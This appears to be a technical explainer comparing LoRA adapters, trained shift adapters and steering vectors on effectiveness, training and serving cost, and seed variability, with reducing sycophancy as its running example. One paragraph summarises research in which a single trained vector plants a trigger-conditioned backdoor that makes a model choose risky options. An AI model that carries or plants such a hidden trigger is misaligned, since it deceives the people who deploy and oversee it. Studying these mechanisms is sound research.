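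For an adapter of any rank, write ΔW for (α/r)BA and μ for the average input to the matrix. Then

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

An adapter's output is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every input, and an input-specific part, which averages to zero across inputs. The average squared length of the output, often called its energy, is therefore the sum of the two parts' energies. For example, suppose an adapter adds (3, 1) to one input and (3, −1) to another. The shared part is (3, 0) and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the shared part has 9/10 of the energy.

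*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, applies this split to rank-8 adapters on every matrix of 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained the adapters on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen are tasks with short labelled answers, such as classifying sentiment or answering science questions. The other nine are behaviours:

- four traits: answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic
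- three transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, or repeating it if a condition holds
- two arbitrary maps: a cipher that replaces the input's first letter, and a table that assigns a word to each first letter

They estimated μ from the last token of held-out prompts, where the model is about to answer. On both the tasks and the behaviours, the shared part accounted for 89% of the energy of the adapters' output on average.

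Much of this agreement comes from the inputs being similar to each other, as in the example with (10, 11) and (11, 10), and would be there without any training. The researchers showed this with a control that used randomly weighted adapters. On the tasks, the changes that trained adapters made to the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with their own mean, compared with 0.84 for random adapters. On the behaviours, the averages were 0.84 for trained adapters and 0.66 for random ones.

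Energy also doesn't show which part affects the answers. In the example above, the input-specific part has only a tenth of the energy but accounts for the entire difference between the two inputs.

### Keeping one part and removing the other

A more direct test is to run the model with only one of the two parts. In one condition, the researchers replaced each adapter's output with its shared part at every matrix and position. In the other, they subtracted the shared part and kept the rest. These are the percentages of the adapters' gain over the original model that remained:

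| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85 | 61 |
| 4 traits | 88 | 33 |
| 3 transformations | 92 | 57 |
| 2 arbitrary maps | 74 | 26 |

The shared part alone keeps most of the gain in every row. Removing it eliminates two-thirds of the gain for the traits, so those adapters depend on it, but the task adapters mostly work without it.

The 85% and 61% can add up to more than 100% because either part may be enough on its own to change an answer. Suppose an answer changes once the correct option's logit rises by 1. If the shared part raises it by 3 and the input-specific part by 2, each will appear to account for the whole gain. So 85% shows that the shared part is usually sufficient for the tasks, but not that the adapter relies on it.

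The 61% also depends on how the researchers removed the shared part. When they subtracted one average at the last token and another at the earlier positions, each estimated from the positions where it was subtracted, 84% of the task gain remained. When they removed everything the adapter added along the shared direction, 75% remained. The shared part itself kept only 70% of the task gain and 55% of the gain on the traits when they averaged μ over all positions in the prompt instead of taking it from the last token.

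Results also varied between benchmarks. The shared part kept 97% of the gain on text classification but 66% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. It kept 84% on the cipher but only 64% on the lookup table, the lowest of all. This would be expected if a constant works best when the model can already do the task, since the model can learn an arbitrary table only from the training data.

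*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* also checks whether LoRA's low rank forces adapters to behave this way. Without the rank limit, the trained changes had high rank and the shared part's energy rose to 95% of the total, so the low rank is not what makes the shared part large. However, the shared part alone kept only 69% of the gain on the traits, compared with 87% for LoRA in the same comparison. This is another sign that a part's energy is a poor guide to what it can do.

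On six behaviours and tasks, adapters kept 83% of their gain when they were active only while the model read the input, and 12% when they were active only while it wrote the answer. This matters for steering because contrastive activation addition adds its vector only after the user's prompt. However, some base models showed the opposite pattern for the pirate and bullet-point traits, so both placements would be worth trying.

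### Training only the constant part

If the shared part is usually enough, it should be possible to train it directly. A shift adapter does this by training one vector per layer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 0.620 for the original models, 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.746 for the shift adapter. The two adapters differed by at most 0.012 on any task and 0.011 on any model. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its average accuracy by only 0.003, so these tasks needed very little capacity.

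The two methods also learned to answer mostly the same questions. Of the questions that one method newly got right, the other also got a median of 82% right, against 51% expected by chance. Two shift adapters trained with different random seeds agreed on 85%. On the tasks, the direction of LoRA's shared part was also related to that of the shift adapter, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for random adapters. Because random adapters don't show this similarity, it is better evidence than the energy figures are that training finds something common to both methods.

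Full fine-tuning scored only 0.718, which is surprising because other studies often find that it matches LoRA. It ran for 500 updates, the same as LoRA, and may have needed a different schedule. The result doesn't show that a constant is generally better than changing every weight.

The researchers chose the learning rate separately for every model, method and task, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The best rates for the shift adapter ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of 1,000, while those for rank-8 LoRA ranged over a factor of 50. Someone who tries only two or three rates could therefore easily conclude that shift adapters don't work.

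### How one push can produce different answers

Adding the same vector to every input can make a model return each input's last word, because the model's later layers are nonlinear.

A simple case is a neuron that outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the push raises z by 2. If z was −3, it becomes −1 and the output stays at zero, but if z was 1, it becomes 3 and the output rises by 2. Attention can also make the effect depend on the prompt, because shifting a query changes which earlier positions it matches, and those positions contain different things in different prompts. The vector selects a computation the model can already do, and the model's own layers apply it to the input.

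In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Training a single fixed vector, added at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to make the model follow this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector shifts the last token's attention queries to match the trigger, so it changes the answer only when the trigger is present. When they restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger no longer had its effect.

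A similar mechanism appears in image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied generators that reinforcement learning had improved, for instance at drawing the words a prompt asks for. Adding fixed vectors to the original generator produced most of the same improvement, although the vectors contained no information about which words to draw. The vectors affected the image mainly through attention to the text. When the parts of the network that draw the image used the unsteered model's text representations instead, only about a fifth of the improvement in drawing text remained.

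For sycophancy, this means a fixed vector could in principle make a model keep its answer after a bare "Are you sure?" and change it after a good argument. This could work only if earlier layers represented the difference between the question and the argument, and later layers could use it.

### Where a trained constant falls short

These results don't establish that steering vectors can replace adapters. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, each of which has problems: that a trained constant matches an adapter on more than short-answer tasks, that steering vectors as people usually build them work like trained constants, and that the behaviour of interest resembles the ones tested.

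The 17 tasks in the shift adapter study ask for a label or a short answer. Results are less even when the model has to work through several steps. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and compared it with a rank-4 LoRA and with training all the weights. These are their accuracies on GSM8K in per cent, after training on the same dataset:

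| Model | Original | One vector per layer | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors did remarkably well given that they are identical at every step of every problem. On the three models without instruction tuning, however, they scored 5 to 7 points below training all the weights, and LoRA closed more than half of that gap. The large gains over the original models need careful interpretation, because to earn a reward, a model had to put the right answer inside a particular formatting command. A score of 0.6% therefore probably reflects how the model formats its answers more than its arithmetic.

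Adila and colleagues report a similar gap. Their main method makes an edit that depends on the input, and it came close to full fine-tuning. They also tested a version with one fixed vector per layer. The fixed vectors' average score over six tasks was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning and 0.4 to 4.2 points below LoRA, depending on the model. The largest shortfall was on ListOps, a test of evaluating nested operations on lists of numbers. Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% on ListOps with fixed vectors and 78.0% with LoRA.

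Tuning may explain part of these gaps. Adila and colleagues tried five learning rates for each configuration, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge covering only a narrow range of settings. The best learning rate for shift adapters can vary widely, so either group could have missed it. Another plausible explanation is that long calculations need changes that depend on the current step, which a constant shift can make only indirectly.

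The clearest limit appears when the model lacks the ability in question. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tests this with copies of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pretraining, trying to make them write in each of 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 scripts and a shift adapter with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41. LoRA could partly make up for the ability missing from the earlier copy, whereas the shift adapter depended on further pretraining to provide it.

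The image results follow the same pattern. On six image models, fixed vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gain from reinforcement learning. An input-dependent adapter with the same number of parameters did not perform detectably better on the image models tested. But when a generator had to learn what a fictional person looks like, the vectors recovered only 68–83% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, and the same-size adapter recovered more.

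A constant can apparently still store a new lookup table if the table is small and the model's own layers can do the lookup. The table here contains only 26 words, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports that a shift adapter trained directly on such a map answers as well as LoRA. But a constant may learn the table less easily. In another of the paper's comparisons, with different prompts and only 160 training answers, the shift adapter gained 0.68 on the two maps and LoRA gained 0.87.

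### Why a trained constant is not an ordinary steering vector

An ordinary steering vector may not match LoRA even where a trained constant does. In the keep-only test, every adapted matrix has its own constant. Qwen2.5-1.5B has seven adapted matrices in each of its 28 layers, so the test uses 196 vectors, some of which change queries and keys directly. A shift adapter has 28 vectors in the residual stream. A typical extracted steering vector is a single direction at one layer and is not trained to produce the behaviour.

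*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compares a shift adapter with extracted steering directions on three types of behaviour. On traits, the adapter scored 0.45 and the best extracted direction scored 0.20. The gap was much wider on transformations (0.87 and 0.10) and maps (0.83 and 0.23). The extraction methods could also add their vectors at every layer, so the number of layers can't explain all of the difference. Most of it probably comes from training.

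In the same study, trained shift adapters kept at least 90% of their gain when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained strength, but lost more than half of it below 0.61 times or above 1.86 times. Rotating the vectors by up to 34° also kept 90% of the gain, but for the traits the limit was only 13° when the rotation was towards another trait's vector. An extracted vector that picks up a little of a neighbouring trait, or has slightly the wrong coefficient, can therefore lose much of its effect.

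Taking averages from an already trained model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Meral and colleagues first averaged the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the activations of image models, then added those averages to the original models. This recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain, while vectors trained to imitate the improved model's outputs recovered at least 90%. For preference scores, the averages had nearly the right direction but were too small. For drawing text, the part of the trained vectors at right angles to the averages produced 96% of the trained vectors' gain, so the averages missed the important direction almost entirely.

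Wang and colleagues found something similar in language models when they studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions that its training texts never state. In one task, the training texts gave distances and directions between real cities and a place called "City 12345", and the model had to identify the city. In another, the model saw only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and had to describe it. A LoRA on one MLP matrix often did at least as well as adapters on every layer, so the researchers could examine exactly what the LoRA added.

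One experiment compared the vectors that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors almost always lay along one line, but the comparison ignored their sign and size. An adapter that pushed one token forwards along that line and another backwards would give the same result. The result therefore fits a rank-1 adapter whose coefficient varies between tokens as well as it fits a steering vector, which adds the same vector at every token.

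To test whether a constant vector could reproduce LoRA's effect, Wang and colleagues averaged the directions LoRA added and used the result as a fixed steering vector. On the function task, it matched LoRA at some early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on every task except the backdoor one, where both methods failed the out-of-context test. For the city and function tasks, however, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so they supplied part of the condition for when it applied.

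Subtracting the activations for a function's code name from those for its real name also gave a vector that worked well in early layers. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference, and vectors from different training runs were dissimilar too. Many directions may produce the same behaviour, so the one that training finds is not necessarily the model's own representation of the concept.

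Putting examples in the prompt seems to work by another mechanism. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, the average change that examples made to the activations was almost at right angles to the shared part of LoRA. Adding that average change to the activations, with no examples in the prompt, kept 64% of the examples' gain on the traits and 46% on the transformations. Many extracted vectors come from contrasting prompts, so this might be one reason their directions differ from those found by training.

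### What this implies for sycophancy

None of the nine behaviours is what an operator trying to reduce sycophancy would want. The shift adapter study did train a "sycophantic" persona for a comparison between models, but that persona flatters everyone, so it needs no judgement about who is right.

The conditional echo and the risky-choice backdoor show that a constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt, but in both cases the condition was the same throughout training and easy to detect in the text. Whether a user has given a good reason is much harder to detect, and a small model may not represent it well. If it doesn't, LoRA might still learn some useful cues from the training data, but it too would be limited by what the model can represent.

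The keep-and-remove test can answer this question for a particular adapter. A researcher who has trained a LoRA on both kinds of conversation would run the model with the full adapter, with only the shared part, and with the shared part removed. Suppose that with the full adapter, the model resists 90% of mistaken users and accepts 85% of good corrections. If the shared part alone gives nearly the same two figures, a shift adapter is probably worth training. If the model still resists 90% of mistaken users but accepts only 40% of good corrections, the shared part has made it stubborn, and it needs the input-specific part to tell the two cases apart.

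## What adapters and steering vectors cost

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-8 LoRA has about 200 times as many trained parameters as a shift adapter, but it doesn't need 200 times the resources. Changing a model's behaviour takes examples, memory and computing time for training, work to find good settings and test them, and storage. It may also make the model run more slowly. Only storage shrinks in proportion to the number of trained parameters, and for a small model it is usually the least expensive item.

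### Memory for training

Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser usually takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. Adam also keeps a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square (4 bytes each). For 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to 24 GB.

With an adapter, only the adapter's parameters need gradients and running averages. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or 3 GB, and the 9.2 million adapter parameters take 16 bytes each, or 0.15 GB, for a total of about 3.2 GB. The table applies the same calculation to other methods, using the parameter counts that *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* gives for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

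| Method | Trained parameters | Memory for weights and training | Saved file at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | 24 GB | 3 GB |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 74 million | 4.2 GB | 148 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.2 million | 3.2 GB | 18 MB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1.2 million | 3.0 GB | 2.4 MB |
| Shift adapter (28 vectors) | 43,008 | 3.0 GB | 86 KB |
| Extracted vector at one layer | none | 3.0 GB | 3 KB |

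Replacing the rank-8 adapter with a shift adapter saves only about 5% of the memory, because the frozen model takes up nearly all of it either way. Compressing the frozen weights saves more. At 4 bits each, as in QLoRA, those weights would take about 0.75 GB. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained adapters on top of 8-bit weights, which reduced the frozen part of a 9-billion-parameter model from 16.7 to 10.2 GiB. This let them train a 27-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU, which is too small to hold that model's 16-bit weights.

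The difference in memory use between training an adapter and full fine-tuning matters more as models grow. Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. The 16-bit weights that stay frozen during adapter training take 16 GB.

### Activations and training time

These figures leave out activations, which an adapter does little to reduce. The gradient for A depends on the input x to the adapted matrix, so the program has to store x from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. It also has to store the inputs to the attention softmax and to the MLP's nonlinear function. A shift adapter needs fewer of these values, because the gradient for its vector doesn't depend on x, but it still needs the inputs to the nonlinear steps.

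A batch of 16 conversations of 512 tokens each contains 8,192 tokens. Keeping one residual-stream vector per token per layer takes 8,192 × 28 × 1,536 × 2 bytes, or 0.70 GB, and the values inside each layer take several times that. With a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the logits take about 2.5 GB, nearly as much as the model itself. Someone short of memory can process one conversation at a time and add up the gradients, or discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which takes longer.

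Training time falls less than memory use, because freezing the weights saves only about a third of the arithmetic. A shift adapter saves no more than that, since backpropagation still has to run from the output to the first layer. With a single trained vector at layer 14 of 28, backpropagation could stop halfway.

As a rule of thumb, full fine-tuning takes six operations per parameter per token, and LoRA takes about four. Three passes over a sycophancy dataset of 2,000 conversations, each 400 tokens long, cover 2.4 million tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA then needs about 4 × 1.5 billion × 2.4 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish in about five minutes, compared with about seven for full fine-tuning. At this model size, the main advantage of LoRA over full fine-tuning is therefore that it uses less memory.

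### Labelled prompts and written replies

Extracting a steering vector requires labelled prompts, whereas training an adapter requires example replies to imitate. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, used both kinds of data to compare steering with adapters on 11 tasks, including refusing toxic requests and writing code in C++. They point out that labelled prompts are much cheaper to produce, since each needs one label rather than a whole reply.

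Hsu and colleagues labelled the prompts for most of their tasks with almost no work. They put each question into two templates, for instance one asking for a C++ solution and one for Python, so the template determined the label. They used up to 200 such prompts per task to extract the vectors. The adapters also required written replies, which came from existing datasets for six tasks and from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, for the other five.

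Ten replies per task were enough to train an adapter, but LoRA did better with 100 on all four models. It did no better with 450. This suggests that a few hundred good examples may be enough for a simple behaviour, although every run used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the larger datasets.

The model can write the replies for the sycophancy adapter itself, so most of the effort goes into checking them. Someone has to confirm that the answers the model defends are correct and that the user's arguments in the contrasting conversations are good enough to justify changing its answer. A multiple-choice dataset for extracting a steering vector also needs correct answers, but building it doesn't require anyone to read replies.

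### Is steering free because it needs no training?

Ostermann and colleagues contrast steering with adapters, which still need a training pipeline and a search for good settings. But their ratings of computational efficiency vary by steering method. They rate extracted vectors as efficient, trained vectors as mixed, and methods that pick directions from a learned dictionary of features as inefficient.

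Extracting a sycophancy vector means running the 500 texts, at 100 tokens each, through the model once, which takes about three seconds on the GPU in the example above. But the vector also needs a coefficient, and finding a good one can take far longer than training an adapter.

Hsu and colleagues timed this search. They tried 20 coefficients for each task, with the same coefficient at every layer. For each coefficient, the model wrote replies of up to 1,024 tokens to ten prompts, and GPT-5 mini or an exact-match test scored them. The comparison was with their own method, CLAS, which computes the coefficient from the activation. At each layer it replaces h with

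h + (c·h + c₀)d

where d is an extracted vector, and c and c₀ are trained on the next-token loss. These are the average times in seconds:

| Model | Grid search for one coefficient | Learning a variable coefficient (CLAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,130 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,623 | 168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,910 | 195 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,604 | 218 |

The grid search took 20 to 49 times as long as learning the coefficient with CLAS, because it had to generate 200 complete replies, and generating a reply takes a separate pass through the model for each token. CLAS trains on existing replies, so the model can process all the tokens of a reply in one pass. It needed at most 80 training passes (ten examples, up to eight times each), plus some for validation. The largest model ran on an H200 GPU and the others on a slower A40.

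A more efficient search would probably narrow the gap. Hsu and colleagues generated replies one at a time, but a GPU can generate all ten replies for a coefficient together in little more time than it takes to generate one. However, they didn't search for the best layer. Trying 20 coefficients at each of seven layers, with ten replies per coefficient, would take 1,400 replies.

The paper doesn't give a training time for LoRA. LoRA used the same loss, ten examples, batch size and limit of eight passes as CLAS, so it probably also took a few minutes at most to train. If so, training LoRA at three learning rates and testing each result would still have been quicker than the grid search for the method that needs no training.

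Training an adapter on more data takes longer. Testing three learning rates on the 2,000-conversation dataset, with three repeats each to allow for variation between runs, would take about 45 minutes. The shift adapter could need a longer search, since its best learning rate varied widely between models and tasks. In either case, finding good settings takes a comparable amount of time to a coefficient search.

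A search could take less compute if it started with multiple-choice questions. Testing 20 coefficients on 250 questions of 100 tokens takes 500,000 tokens of forward passes and no generation, or about 30 seconds on the example GPU. The researcher would still need to generate free-text replies for the best few coefficients, because Raj found that multiple-choice and free-text results can disagree. Choosing a fixed coefficient by its next-token loss would also avoid generation, but Hsu and colleagues found that this gave lower accuracy than grid search on all four models.

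Some trained vectors need a long training run. Sinii and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on datasets of 8,790 and 12,000 mathematics problems. They claim that this drastically reduces computation, but don't report training times. The saving is probably modest, because a model has to generate just as many attempts to train a vector as to train an adapter. Tran and Yu point out that generating these attempts takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning.

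### What this comes to in money

GPU rental prices vary by provider and change often, so it's easiest to count GPU-hours and multiply by the current price. At an illustrative $1 per hour, the grid search on Qwen2.5-7B would cost about $1, learning the CLAS coefficient about 5 cents, and nine runs of the sycophancy adapter about 75 cents.

Fine-tuning services often charge by the training token. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, one run of 2.4 million tokens would cost $2.40. At the same rate, an LLM judge that reads 1,400 replies, at 500 tokens each including its rubric, would process 700,000 tokens and cost 70 cents. Even if real prices are several times higher, the largest expense for one behaviour in a small model is likely to be the time people spend writing test conversations, checking replies and finding out whether the judge is reliable.

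### Storing many variants

Storage matters mainly to operators with many versions of a model. With full fine-tuning, 1,000 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 3 TB. Adapters need only one copy of the base model plus a small file for each version (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). The base model and 1,000 rank-8 adapters would take about 21 GB, including 18 GB for the adapters. The vectors for 1,000 shift adapters would add only 86 MB to the base model.

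A server has to hold the adapters it is using in GPU memory, which is more expensive than disk space. The same memory holds the key-value cache, which stores what attention needs from the earlier tokens of every ongoing conversation. A hundred rank-64 adapters would take nearly 15 GB, five times as much as the model itself, and leave less room for conversations. An operator with hundreds of behaviours therefore has a reason to use the lowest rank that works, or to use steering vectors instead.

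### Running the model with an adapter

A merged adapter adds no computation when the model runs, but each merged model is a separate copy. A server can't put requests for different merged models in the same batch.

Merging also works badly with compressed weights. Suppose a weight is 0.10 and the next value the format allows is 0.12. If an adapter adds 0.005, the result rounds back to 0.10. Rounding removes any change smaller than half the gap between allowed values, here 0.01. Tran and Yu note that this can erase small fine-tunes, so serving programs keep the adapter separate.

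A separate adapter slows the model down more than you would expect from its size. Tran and Yu tested one rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with one request at a time and default settings. The adapter added 16% to latency with 16-bit weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights.

Most of this added time is fixed delay. The GPU multiplies by A and then by B in small separate steps, which took about 13 microseconds per matrix on an H100, although reading A and B from memory takes only about one. Compressing the base model speeds up everything except these steps, so their share of the time grows. Lowering the rank would probably help little, because it shrinks A and B but not the fixed delay.

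Better software can remove much of the delay. Tran and Yu's program multiplies by A while the GPU is still loading the large weight matrix, then adds B's contribution as it writes the result. For one layer of Qwen3-8B on an H100, this cut the adapter's extra time from 53 to 12 microseconds. For models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on that generation of GPUs, each token took 12–24% less time than with vLLM's fastest settings.

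Serving many adapters at once slows generation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The time per generated token rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 for Mistral-7B. Part of the increase came from unnecessary work. One block of 16 rows can process ten requests that use the same adapter, but vLLM launches 16 blocks for every adapter in case the whole batch needs it. Launching only enough blocks for the largest group of requests sharing an adapter cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

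Li and colleagues also switch adapters off partway through a reply. Together, the two changes raised the number of requests served per second by up to three times and lowered accuracy by a relative average of 2.9%. How early the adapter could be switched off without much loss of accuracy varied by task. On a medical test, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.6 points when it dropped the adapter after the first generated token, which avoided 92% of the adapter's work during generation. The losses were larger on school mathematics and science questions. The results cover only tasks with checkable answers. A persona or a refusal to flatter has to last through the whole reply, so an operator would need to test this on longer conversations.

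With only a few adapters, the overhead may be hard to notice. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports minimal overhead from three adapters on a 4-bit Qwen3-8B. Throughput on one consumer GPU rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second as simultaneous requests increased from 16 to 64. However, the comparison test without adapters used a different workload. Tran and Yu's 43% figure comes from testing the same model in the same 4-bit format with and without an adapter, and is better evidence for a single user. Both results could be right, since a busy server spreads the fixed delay over many requests.

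Switching adapters in the middle of a conversation can add another delay. The cached keys and values were computed before the switch, and the newly adapted model would have computed different ones, so the server normally has to process the conversation again. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a serving program that lets adapters reuse the base model's cache. One intended use is to have an adapter check the base model's answer, for instance for signs of a jailbreak. Dietz and colleagues' honest persona follows the same pattern.

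### Running the model with a steering vector

A steering vector needs very little arithmetic. Adding one vector at each of 28 layers takes 43,008 additions per token, compared with about 1.5 billion multiplications for the model itself. It should also cause less fixed delay than a separate adapter. If a server groups each layer's matrices into four multiplications, as vLLM does for Qwen3-8B, an adapter adds two steps to each, or 224 steps per token over 28 layers. A shift adapter adds 28 steps, and a single-layer vector adds one. These are counts of operations, not measured times, but they suggest that a vector adds less computation and delay than an adapter when each request needs a different behaviour.

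Variable coefficients can require more computation. CLAS needs only one extra measurement of the activation per layer, but Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier method that roughly doubles the computation. It sets the coefficient for each token by comparing the steered and unsteered models, which takes two forward passes per token.

Access is the greater obstacle to steering, because an operator has to change activations while the model runs. This takes a few lines of code in a research library, but a fast serving program may need modification. A customer of a hosted model usually receives only text and so can't add a vector. Tran and Yu report that several services train adapters for customers on shared base models, so LoRA may be available where steering isn't. An operator who controls the weights can store a fixed vector as a bias instead of changing activations at run time, but each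 behaviour then needs its own set of biases. A system prompt doesn't require access to weights or activations. It adds tokens to every conversation, but a server can process a shared prompt once and reuse the cached result.

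## How reliably adapters train on small models

A five-minute training run saves time only if the adapter works, and an adapter can work in four senses. Training converges if the loss falls and the model still writes normal text. The result is repeatable if training again with another random seed produces the same behaviour. Coverage is good if the behaviour appears on most of the inputs where it should. The adapter survives deployment if the behaviour persists when the adapter runs in other software, on a compressed model or alongside a second adapter. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others, so each needs its own test.

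### One failure of each kind

Some of Lee and colleagues' runs on Gemma-3-1B clearly failed to converge. With a batch size of 128, plain LoRA averaged 20.3% on mathematics at a learning rate of 0.0011 but only 0.1% at 0.0036. DoRA averaged 12.9% over three runs at an intermediate rate of 0.002, with a standard deviation of 10.0 points. One of those three runs may have collapsed while the others trained fairly well, since two scores of about 18.7% and one of about 1.3% would give those figures.

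Bad data can make a result unrepeatable. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that results varied widely between seeds when Llama-2 models were trained on a classification task with 40% of the labels wrong. The paper attributes this to the noise putting training near a threshold, where the seed can determine whether the model ends up sound or collapsed.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The median model reached 89% accuracy on inputs like its training data, and models that never generalised to other inputs did as well on these familiar inputs as models that generalised. Changing the fine-tuning seed made little difference except in borderline models, so someone whose adapter generalises poorly may gain more from trying another base model than from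 rerunning the training. However, this study isn't specifically about LoRA.

Hsu and colleagues found that removing the prompt template can sharply reduce how well a model follows instructions. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored 91% with a template that marked the instruction and the place for the response, but 47% without it. Qwen2.5-7B dropped only from 95% to 91%. Neither model had an adapter, but deploying an adapter with a different template from the one used in training creates the same kind of mismatch.

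### How much results vary between seeds

For LoRA, the seed determines the starting values of A and the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats a rerun with a new seed as the control for every other experiment, because it shows how much scores vary when only the seed changes. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

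Hsu and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters with four seeds and averaged each adapter's scores over 11 tasks. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging over tasks hides most of the variation on individual tasks. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.6 for the average implies about 0.6 × √11 = 2 points for a typical task. The difference between two single runs on such a task would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a 4-point improvement from one run of each recipe would be weak evidence that one recipe is better.

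*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports an apparent steady benefit from more training data that disappeared with new random seeds. The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained with QLoRA on datasets of four sizes. With seed 42, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the dataset grew, but with three new seeds, the average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size.

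Fixing the random seed doesn't eliminate variation between training runs. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs of one method on phi-1.5 with the same seed varied about as much (standard deviation 0.24 points) as six runs with different seeds (0.25 points). The training program hadn't forced the GPU to use deterministic calculations. Three runs are also too few to measure the variation reliably. After three seeds, one method appeared to have 71 times the variance of another, but after six the ratio was 1.2.

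Small datasets seem to make results less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation was 3.6 points on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, and 0.3 points on QQP, a very large set of question pairs (variances of 12.83 and 0.07). The paper suggests dataset size and task difficulty as likely reasons. Behaviour datasets are usually closer in size to COPA. The paper also found no sign that any seed, including the popular 42, is generally better.

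Very low ranks may add to the variation in the smallest models. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model to write database queries. Rank-2 adapters scored 38.6%, 27.8% and 27.6% across three seeds, while full fine-tuning scored between 69.8% and 71.2%. The result may not apply to a simple behaviour in a billion-parameter model, because the model tested was far smaller and its rank-2 adapters clearly lacked capacity.

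An adapter's unintended effects can be less repeatable than its intended one. *Persona Lenses* (2026) trained vision-language models to look at pictures as people with particular interests would. At both 4 and 9 billion parameters, every seed improved on the original model for interests in fashion and travel. But with one training method, the 4-billion-parameter model also shifted its gaze for personas who liked rock music or knitting, interests that should have made no difference. Each of these effects appeared in three of five seeds, so a single run could have missed them.

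It's better to compare two runs by their outputs than by their weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 adapters that differed only in their seed. Two adapters' weight changes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The starting values of A are random and change little during training, so the weights look unrelated even when the adapters do nearly the same thing.

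### Causes, symptoms and checks

Most failed adapters have one of a few causes, and each has a fairly cheap check:

| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | The loss jumps, or replies become repetitive or empty | Train again at a third of the rate |
| Learning rate too low | The loss is still falling at the end and replies have barely changed | Train again at three times the rate |
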